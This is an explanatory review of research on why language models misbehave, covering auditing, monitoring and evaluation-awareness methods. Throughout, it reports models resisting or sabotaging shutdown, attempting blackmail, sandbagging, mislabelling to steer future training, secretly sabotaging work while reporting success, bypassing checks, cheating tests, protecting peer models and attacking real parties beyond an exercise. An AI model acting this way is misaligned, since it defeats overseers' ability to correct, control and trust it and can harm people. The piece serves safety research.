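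## Can observers tell why a language model misbehaved?

When a model does something harmful in a real task, the people responding need to know whether it understood what it was doing. Researchers call a harmful act *misalignment* if the system knew the act went against what people wanted, and a *mistake* if it didn't know. For example, a coding agent might delete the program that monitors it. If it was trying to speed up a slow computer, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should solve the problem. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way around the filter.

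### Models that disabled a shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 initial runs.

When AI models sabotaged a shutdown script in Palisade's tests, many readers saw this as self-preservation, but the models may have been trying to finish their task. Palisade had asked them to finish a set of problems, which they couldn't do on a computer that was off. When it added an instruction to allow the shutdown, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of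 runs where Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

Palisade also tested for a survival motive. It warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again" after a shutdown, and every model it tested resisted shutdown more. Palisade wrote that this suggested survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, but that the models had probably recognised the unrealistic warning as fiction. When Palisade asked models to explain their behaviour, they often said they had needed to finish the task. One said it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, although it had been told to do the opposite.

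Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Without any instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. In many of the others it did something fairly harmless, such as trying to submit its answers early. With an instruction to allow the shutdown, it complied in 84 percent, but in some of the remaining runs it tried to rename the script or remove the computer's permission to run it. When the researchers told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 500.

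Telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model made no difference. The researchers kept the instruction that gave shutdown precedence, which weakens this as evidence against a preference for survival. A model with a mild preference for survival might still comply if it had a stronger preference for following instructions, and the researchers accepted that such a preference could exist.

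Their most informative test used the original instructions but moved the shutdown request to the end, after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Finishing the work removes any reason to resist shutdown if a system's only goal is to finish, but not if its goal is to keep running.

Gemini's reasoning texts suggested that it had also misread the situation. In 89 percent of the runs where it was told to allow the shutdown but did not comply, the texts contained speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

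### What the two sides agree on

Palisade replied that it had tried an instruction giving shutdown precedence and that some models had still resisted. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording in their own version of the experiment and found it less effective than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials, despite clear instructions not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it came in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers write, although OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'.

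These results are compatible. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is probably below 0.3 percent, but only for that model, wording and task. The DeepMind researchers showed that clear instructions can eliminate the behaviour in three models, but they did not show that clear instructions always will.

Palisade also said it had never claimed the models had a general survival motive, and its report did treat survival as one hypothesis among several. Palisade and one of the DeepMind researchers now agree that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks. Readers who inferred a fear of death were therefore right that the models would resist, but probably wrong about the reason.

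The remaining disagreement is about what this implies for more capable systems. If a model takes its goals from its prompt, as the DeepMind researchers think happened here, its users can write limits into the prompt too. Their critics reply that even without a survival instinct, a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They add that the model may find many other harmful ways to pursue its goal, and nobody can list them all in a prompt.

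### Ten alarming behaviours

The shutdown experiment is one of ten cases in a 2026 review where investigators later found a benign explanation for alarming behaviour. In another, testers planted fake defamatory material about Anthropic in search results given to its model Claude Opus 4.5. The model reported invented results instead, which could look like deception on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic concluded that Claude had mistaken the planted text for a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Claude had been trained to ignore such attacks.

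The reviewers investigated some of the cases themselves. They asked the language model Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths in general, and gave it some problems to check its progress. Kimi often copied answers to those problems into the prompt. It stopped copying them when the software made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The reviewers inferred that Kimi had shown poor judgement rather than cheated deliberately. But a deliberate cheat might also stop if repeatedly asked about cheating, so this test doesn't clearly distinguish the two explanations.

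In the best-known case, described in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude controlled a fictional company's email account. Claude learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m., and it tried to blackmail him. Most of the models Anthropic tested still tried blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement system had the same goals as they did, so a conflict of goals can't be the whole explanation.

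The system prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for "your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues later removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86 to 18 percent. In a separate analysis, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning text, which a reader would naturally have taken for the motive, had a negligible effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

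The instruction clearly had a large effect, but a model that blackmails someone in 18 percent of runs without it is still dangerous. The fall in the rate also doesn't explain why the instruction mattered. It may have prompted Claude to play a role, or to notice a threat to goals it already had.

Other experiments also found that models' behaviour depended on the prompt. Elstner summarises a study in which models almost never schemed in four realistic settings, though Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 3 percent of runs in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency could raise the rate sharply, but extracts from prompts in commercial use rarely did. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities for sabotage during coding tasks in Google's own research code. The models schemed only when the prompt encouraged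 agency or gave them a hidden goal, and then only sometimes. Since the blackmail experiment, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely eliminated such behaviour in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other recent models, according to *From 8B to Frontier*, which tested 22 models.

### Are the ten cases typical, and are they benign?

The ten cases can't show how often alarming behaviour has a benign explanation, because the reviewers chose them to persuade readers that it often does and didn't count the investigations that ended differently. In about half of the cases, developers were studying their own models and had an interest in a reassuring answer.

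Calling some of these explanations "benign" is also generous. Anthropic investigated why its model Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive actions that users wouldn't have endorsed, and attributed them to an overzealous drive to complete the user's task. If the model knew that the user would object and went ahead, this was misalignment by the definition above, even if it was trying to help. In another of the ten cases, Gemini models recognised that they were in a test for a particular kind of misbehaviour, and deliberately misbehaved. That may be harmless in a test, but a model can also mistake a real situation for a test.

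Investigators also disagree about individual cases. One of the ten concerns *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Models took an arithmetic test after reading documentation that said any model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. Some then sandbagged. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why did my model do that?*, argued that the models interpreted the documentation as a request to fail. The researchers added a log entry saying that the developers had meant to hide the passage from models, but that the policy still applied. A model trying to get deployed would have had as much reason to fail as before, yet both DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 stopped sandbagging.

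Singh and colleagues wrote that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier study of o3, objected, citing data from that study. Across many versions of the prompt that didn't mention deployment, o3 still did worse when a high score would keep it from being used or make it lose knowledge, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered one of their main objections and said they regretted the sentence about both models. They remained confident about R1, whose reasoning text they could read in full.

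Schoen also argued that some change to the prompt can make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance proves little. Singh and colleagues replied that they hadn't searched for a change that worked on o3, but had developed their changes on R1 and then tried them once on o3. This makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't explain Schoen's data. Another reader, working with Claude Opus 4.6, noticed that all the group's investigations had ended in less alarming explanations. Claude asked whether the methods were good at detecting scheming or only at explaining it away. Answering that would require testing them on a model known to scheme.

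### Models that recognised the conflict

Confusion is a less plausible explanation for some newer cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models judged transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing an instruction, such as to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label whether Claude had complied, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave the same way.

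When the prompt said that the correct label would teach future models to obey harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 judgements. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would have this effect instead, its error rate fell to 3.3 percent. The transcripts and correct answers were the same, so carelessness can't explain the difference. In their reasoning, the judges often wrote that Claude had refused, then argued against the correct label because of its effect on future models. Even when it could decline to answer, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7 percent of cases.

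Some of the errors came from ambiguity. Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled 27.8 percent of the transcripts when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and judges in that condition often treated a justified refusal as compliance with a higher rule. A stricter definition reduced Mythos Preview's error rate under the original warning from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, although it then often refused to give a label. But someone who saw only the wrong labels would probably have assumed they were all ordinary errors. Observers can therefore mistake a deliberate act for a blunder, as well as the reverse.

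In a second experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project it had objected to. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros, so the training procedure had no effect, and then reported success. It wrote in its reasoning text that the key was "to intervene subtly". It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as estimates of how often models misbehave in practice, because they adjusted the scenarios until they found failures. Gemini's output mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of the 20 runs. Such *evaluation awareness* can change how a model behaves, but secret sabotage was about as common in the runs without such a mention (4 of 8) as in those with one (7 of 12).

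### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming has repeated the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new phrase, though she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest sentence was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

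Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, make four criticisms of scheming research: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely add that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which might have been poor play rather than cheating.

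To show how much a frightening story can affect people's reactions, they imagine a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would worry if it sometimes recommended one and sometimes the other. They argue that many scheming experiments have the same structure, with shutdown or blackmail in place of dessert. The comparison fits Palisade's first experiment well, because the models had two aims and were not told which took priority. It fits the later results less well, because the instructions clearly said which aim took priority and a model still followed the other one 97 percent of the time.

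Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending". They compare a language model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves offstage. A researcher who had worked on four of the papers they criticise replied that the comparison supports using such words, because if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and aims. The researcher added that the character users nearly always meet is the helpful assistant.

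The same researcher agreed that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave, but argued that they matter less for an *existence proof*, which shows only that something can happen. If a developer claims that its model never breaks a certain rule, one clear violation refutes the claim. This is right, and it is a good reason to publish single cases, but a single case doesn't show why the model broke the rule. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call proves that the player can make bad calls. To find out whether the player is cheating, a spectator would need to see more calls and check whether the errors favour the player.

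### Minds that researchers missed

Scientists have also made mistakes by refusing to attribute minds to animals. An essay in Asterisk describes how behaviourists, reacting against credulous stories about clever animals, insisted on explaining behaviour without mentioning thoughts or beliefs. When Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees using sticks to fish for termites in 1960, many scientists dismissed her as sentimental. Researchers now accept that many animals use tools, and the essay reports a consensus that primates can model what others believe and intend.

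Some animal experiments failed to find abilities because the tests didn't suit the animals. Gibbons ignored tools lying on the ground, and researchers concluded that gibbons couldn't use tools. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poor at picking things up from flat surfaces. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. A failure to find scheming in a language model may likewise reflect the design of the test, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

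The essay, from the time of GPT-4, gives an early example of the same error with AI. The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that programs like ChatGPT might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". Readers tried it on ChatGPT and found that it understood. Goodall's critics and Washoe's trainers both decided too early what they were seeing, and better observations corrected them, so the history of animal research doesn't favour either assumption about a model's mind.

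### Peer preservation

A 2026 dispute shows how much the name given to a behavior can suggest about its motive. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, such as grading its poor work. None were told to protect the other model, but all eight sometimes did. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a good working history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and called the shutdown unethical.

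The explanation for some earlier cases doesn't obviously apply here. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost entirely stopped scheming to avoid their own shutdown once the prompt no longer stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, said that her team's prompts had never contained such language and that the team did not know why the models behaved as they did. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models.

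Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes a critic who thought it more accurate to say that "models are just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the name "peer-preservation" described an outcome and didn't imply a motive. The paper's abstract blurs this distinction by calling peer preservation a goal that models pursue.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that they protected other models and did so more when the two models had worked well together. The rates were less stable, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model with the same settings.

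The replication then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not protect the human significantly more or less than the AI. The experiment used about 50 runs per condition, as in the main replication, so it could have missed a moderate difference. But if models protect people about as much as other models, loyalty to fellow AIs is a poor explanation. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would fit the results better, as would imitation of how people treat their colleagues.

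In the replication, a language model also classified the reasoning texts of Kimi K2.5 and its successor, Kimi K3. When these models protected a peer by copying its files to another server, the texts usually contained both an acknowledgment that this conflicted with the instructions and a justification for it. If the texts are accurate, the copying was deliberate misalignment rather than a mistake. But the justifications varied, and longer texts tended to contain more of them, so observers can't tell from them which consideration, if any, made the models act.

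## Which tests of behaviour reveal the reason more reliably?

Investigators can often learn more about a model's reasons by rerunning it in an altered situation than by studying what it originally did. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, describes a two-step protocol. Researchers first read the model's reasoning text to form hypotheses about why it acted as it did, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment, meaning the files, tools and messages the model works with. Researchers also call this work *model forensics*.

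Reasoning texts can leave out what drove an answer, but they can also suggest explanations that an investigator would never have thought of. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, its reasoning text referred to a suspected prompt injection. Few people who saw only the invented results would have guessed this.

An investigator can test a hypothesis by changing the situation in two ways. She can remove a suspected cause and see how much less often the behaviour occurs. She can also work out what else should happen if the hypothesis is true, and test for that. For example, if a model takes shortcuts to save effort, it should take fewer of them when there is less work to do. In theory, being able to choose experiments helps an observer, and these are two practical ways to do so.

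### An email to investors

In one investigation, researchers asked Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. A legal review in the company's files showed that the company's largest client was a government agency in Myanmar that used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65 percent of runs. In the others, it refused the task or improved the pitch without mentioning the surveillance.

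Kimi's reasoning texts suggested several possible motives, including ethical objections, legal duties and a wish to protect the investors or the company. When the researchers replaced the surveillance with something harmless, disclosure fell to zero, so Kimi wasn't adding warnings to every pitch. They then restored the surveillance and tried to remove one motive at a time. When they removed the ethical content by having the product track vehicles instead of people, the disclosure rate fell from 65 to 35 percent. Telling Kimi the investors faced no financial risk lowered it only to 54 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers removed several factors together.

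Kimi probably wasn't trying to protect the company. When the researchers added that disclosure would most likely put the company out of business, Kimi still disclosed the surveillance in 57 percent of runs.

How often Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended heavily on the recipient. It did so in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 56 percent to a possible buyer, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. The researchers concluded that Kimi mainly wanted to warn people who were about to make a decision with incomplete information. This is plausible, but the recipient also affects what is normal to write, so even an employee who was horrified by the surveillance might not mention it in a letter to the landlord.

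The researchers also asked Kimi to justify its edits to the email. When it disclosed the surveillance, it cited investor protection in every run, legal compliance in 97 percent and ethical concerns in 84 percent. But removing the ethical content had nearly three times as large an effect as removing the risk to investors. A motive can be present in every run without being the strongest, so how often it is cited does not show how strong it is. When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the experiment.

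DeepSeek R1, an older model, gave a clearer result in another of the group's tests. R1 had to take a maths test and report anything suspicious about it. It found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had secretly made the questions easier so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 47 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead. Other models' rates fell by half at most.

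R1's reasoning texts contained an unusual explanation, "We are the same model, so we must be consistent". R1 may also have found a note from itself more believable, but not by enough to explain the result. It expressed doubt about the note in 12 percent of runs when the note came from its earlier copy and 17 percent when it came from the developer. When the researchers had R1 repeatedly rewrite any sentence about the earlier copy's identity as it reasoned, concealment fell from 47 to 33 percent, so these sentences did influence R1's choice but don't account for the whole effect.

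### A model that took shortcuts

*Model Incrimination* investigated why Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, sometimes avoided work. Kimi's task was to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The check found many existing errors in the library and blocked the change until someone fixed them. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, contrary to its instructions. Its reasoning texts included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

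If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. The researchers also considered whether Kimi had wrongly concluded that it shouldn't fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when asked what someone else should do in the same position, but it never did. Together, these results are good evidence that Kimi used the workaround to save effort.

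They don't establish whether Kimi knew the shortcut went against the user's wishes, which would make it misalignment. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew this might try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. One option was a narrow review that would miss the shortcut. Kimi did not choose it more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors.

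The researchers could not rule out misalignment on this evidence. Kimi might have suspected it was being tested, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up. The last possibility is realistic because some models break rules openly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the later model Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 coding tasks by writing its solution to pass a faulty test. In 70 of the 83, it clearly explained that the test contradicted the task and asked the team to correct it, so it knew about the conflict and did not try to hide what it had done. A behavioural test that checks only for concealment would miss this kind of cheating.

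The same study shows why investigators shouldn't just ask a model how it would behave. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one only twice but cheated in all 120 coding tasks. Across all the models and levels of pressure, a model's stated willingness to take shortcuts had almost no correlation (0.08) with how often it cheated.

### The limits of changing the situation

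Changing one sentence may change several things for the model. Replacing surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles makes the client's conduct less unethical, but may also make it seem more lawful and less embarrassing for investors. To check the effect of the change, the researchers examined Kimi K2.5's justifications. Human rights no longer appeared in them, and ethical motives of any kind fell from 84 to 26 percent. This confirms that the change removed most of the ethical content, but doesn't rule out that it changed other things too.

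Changing a single factor can also miss a real cause when other causes are enough to produce the behaviour. When the researchers moved the client from Myanmar to Sweden and changed nothing else, disclosure fell only from 65 to 59 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. After they had removed several other factors, including the suggestion that the email was misleading, the same move lowered disclosure from 19 to 3 percent. Kimi seems to have had enough other reasons to disclose the surveillance that the country hardly mattered until those reasons were removed.

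The number of combinations doubles with each factor that can be present or absent, so six factors give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the situation. To measure each rate to within about ten percentage points, the investigator needs roughly 100 runs per version, or 6,400 in all. She will usually have to test only some of the combinations and choose them using her own ideas about what matters.

A failed prediction is also hard to interpret. If Kimi K2 Thinking had used the workaround just as often when there were fewer errors, the researchers might have been wrong to think it was lazy, or the remaining errors might still have been enough to deter it. They therefore recommend changing one's mind very little after a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked.

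Nobody knows the true reason for the behaviour in these investigations, so the conclusions cannot be checked against it. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments instead. If two independent experiments each favour laziness over confusion by 3 to 1, together they favour laziness by 9 to 1. But if both results could come from the same misunderstanding of the prompt, the second experiment may add almost nothing, leaving the odds close to 3 to 1.

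Investigators may be unable to rerun a real incident. They need at least a full record of the messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even then, a website the model used may have changed, or the model may act differently. Research on an autonomous agent, cited in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), identified this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. If the model does something in one run in a thousand, an investigator who reruns it 100 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it again.

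The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to rely on imitations when it investigated an incident in its own tests in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it attempted an attack through software that other people relied on.

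*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated too, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only the reasoning text might conclude that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it could recognise the harm, though they can't prove that it did so while attacking.

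### A hidden objective and four teams

Researchers can test these methods by training a model to have a particular objective and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a program that scores their answers and sometimes gives high scores for the wrong things. The researchers trained a language model to exploit such flaws, using fictional documents that described 52 of them, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model not to reveal its objective.

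The model also exploited flaws it had read about but had never practised exploiting. This makes the ground truth more convincing, because a model that had only learned a list of habits would not be expected to add new ones.

Four teams knew something was wrong with the model but not what, and had up to three days to find out. The three teams that had the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing answers.

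The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to establish how much. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a 25 percent chance that it was the team with less access. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Three successes out of three also don't mean that teams with full access nearly always succeed, because all three would succeed about 5 percent of the time even if each had only a 37 percent chance.

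*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game that supports the same conclusion. Sending messages to the models and reading their answers was not enough to identify which ones were sandbagging. This task is harder in one respect, because a sandbagging model can look exactly like one that lacks the ability.

### Auditing 56 models

Games between human teams are hard to repeat, because nobody who has learned the answer can play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it many more models to examine. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another is quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every version not to confess to its behaviour.

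The investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. With its best additional tool, a third model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58 percent.

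These figures overstate how useful the investigator would be in practice, because a company deciding what to do about a model would rather have one reliable conclusion than ten suggestions of which nine may be wrong. The figures also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model. With the type that was hardest to audit, the investigator succeeded only 22 percent of the time on average across all tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

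Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less than the best tools for prompting it. This is consistent with the four-team game, because access to a model's internals helps only investigators who can interpret what they find. Sheshadri and colleagues say the raw results were too long and noisy for the AI investigator to use directly. They also didn't give it the training data, which may have been what helped the human teams most.

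Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts. A tool that picks out concepts in a model's internal activity showed some related to regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then asked about those subjects and identified the scepticism in eight of 16 attempts.

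The failures resemble the mistakes people make. One model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigator interpreted it as flattery. Such summaries also often led investigators to test for self-preservation, which they rarely considered otherwise. Investigators who read summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and missed some behaviours that the chat-only group found.

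Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered model often confessed to faults it didn't have. These false confessions misled the investigator, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking an idea was easier than thinking of the right one. The students who judged the wolf classifier had a similar problem if they never thought of snow. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), which describes another set of auditing games, also reports that effective methods for auditing language models needed some hint about the unwanted behaviour. Real investigations may have an advantage because they usually begin with something the model has done, and the difficulty is explaining it.

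AuditBench gives more evidence about finding a behaviour than about explaining it. An investigator who reports that a model always flatters the user has succeeded, even if she doesn't know why it does. The hidden behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because the narrow training used to produce them tends to leave clear traces inside a model. A tendency that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be harder to detect.

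### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, which has become common, can make this false. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as usual. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance about as often whether or not it wrote that the funding email might be a test. The researchers distinguish between noticing that a situation is artificial and working out what the test is measuring. A model that knows only that the situation is artificial has no clear way to adjust its behaviour to get a good result.

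Other models do change their behaviour when told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When a sentence was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the results tentative. The sentence may also have reminded Fable 5.2 that people cared how it did the task, in which case awareness of a test doesn't fully explain the fall.

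Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reports experiments in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding such awareness reduced it. These experiments give more direct evidence that awareness affects behaviour than comparing runs in which a model happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't, since those runs may differ in other ways.

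A model's suspicion that it is being tested can have a large effect on an evaluation. Suppose a model cheats in 7 percent of the runs in which it suspects a test and 34 percent of the others, and it suspects a test in 96 percent of an evaluator's runs. The evaluator will see it cheat in about 8 percent of runs (0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34). If users' ordinary tasks never make it suspicious, they will see it cheat in 34 percent of runs, about four times as often.

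Evaluation awareness also makes a counterfactual test harder to interpret. If a model stops misbehaving after an investigator adds a sentence clarifying the user's wishes, the model may have been confused before, or the new sentence may have made the test more obvious. A similar ambiguity arose in tests that followed the July incident, in which newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

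Evaluators have tried to make their tests more realistic. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Claude models from 2025 couldn't reliably tell ordinary tasks in the simulation from real use. But when asked to look for tests, the models could still recognise the ones designed to detect misalignment, because the tasks themselves looked suspicious.

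In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 recordings of real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had an AI continue it in the role of the user. The continuation gave the model an opportunity to overstep, for example by asking for a change to a file that the model had no permission to edit. An AI judge compared these sessions with real ones and rated the continued session more realistic 42 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for the original sessions, which were entirely real, and 29 percent for sessions that an AI had invented from the beginning.

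Models showed signs of suspecting a test in only five of the 900 audits, compared with one of 100 real sessions. Lim and Neo then added an explicit rule against bypassing file permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, which suggests that they had assumed it was acceptable. Kimi K3 still did it sometimes. Because it had been given the rule, misunderstanding the user's wishes is a much less convincing explanation, although it may have overlooked the rule or thought that finishing the task mattered more.

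A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. For the main examples in the summer 2026 misalignment study, Anthropic chose runs where the model never mentioned being evaluated, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access to models, including their internal workings.

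Anthropic has examined models' internal activity for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32 and 36 percent. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The results don't show whether Mythos 5.2 would behave better or worse if it believed nobody was testing it.

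## What does this mean for oversight that judges a model's intent?

People who oversee AI systems often have to judge what a model was trying to do before anyone has investigated it properly, most clearly when they review incidents. OpenAI runs an automated monitor on the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from staff deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for rare cases such as coherent scheming, so a reviewer can't assign it without forming a view about the model's motive. No real conversation reached that level.

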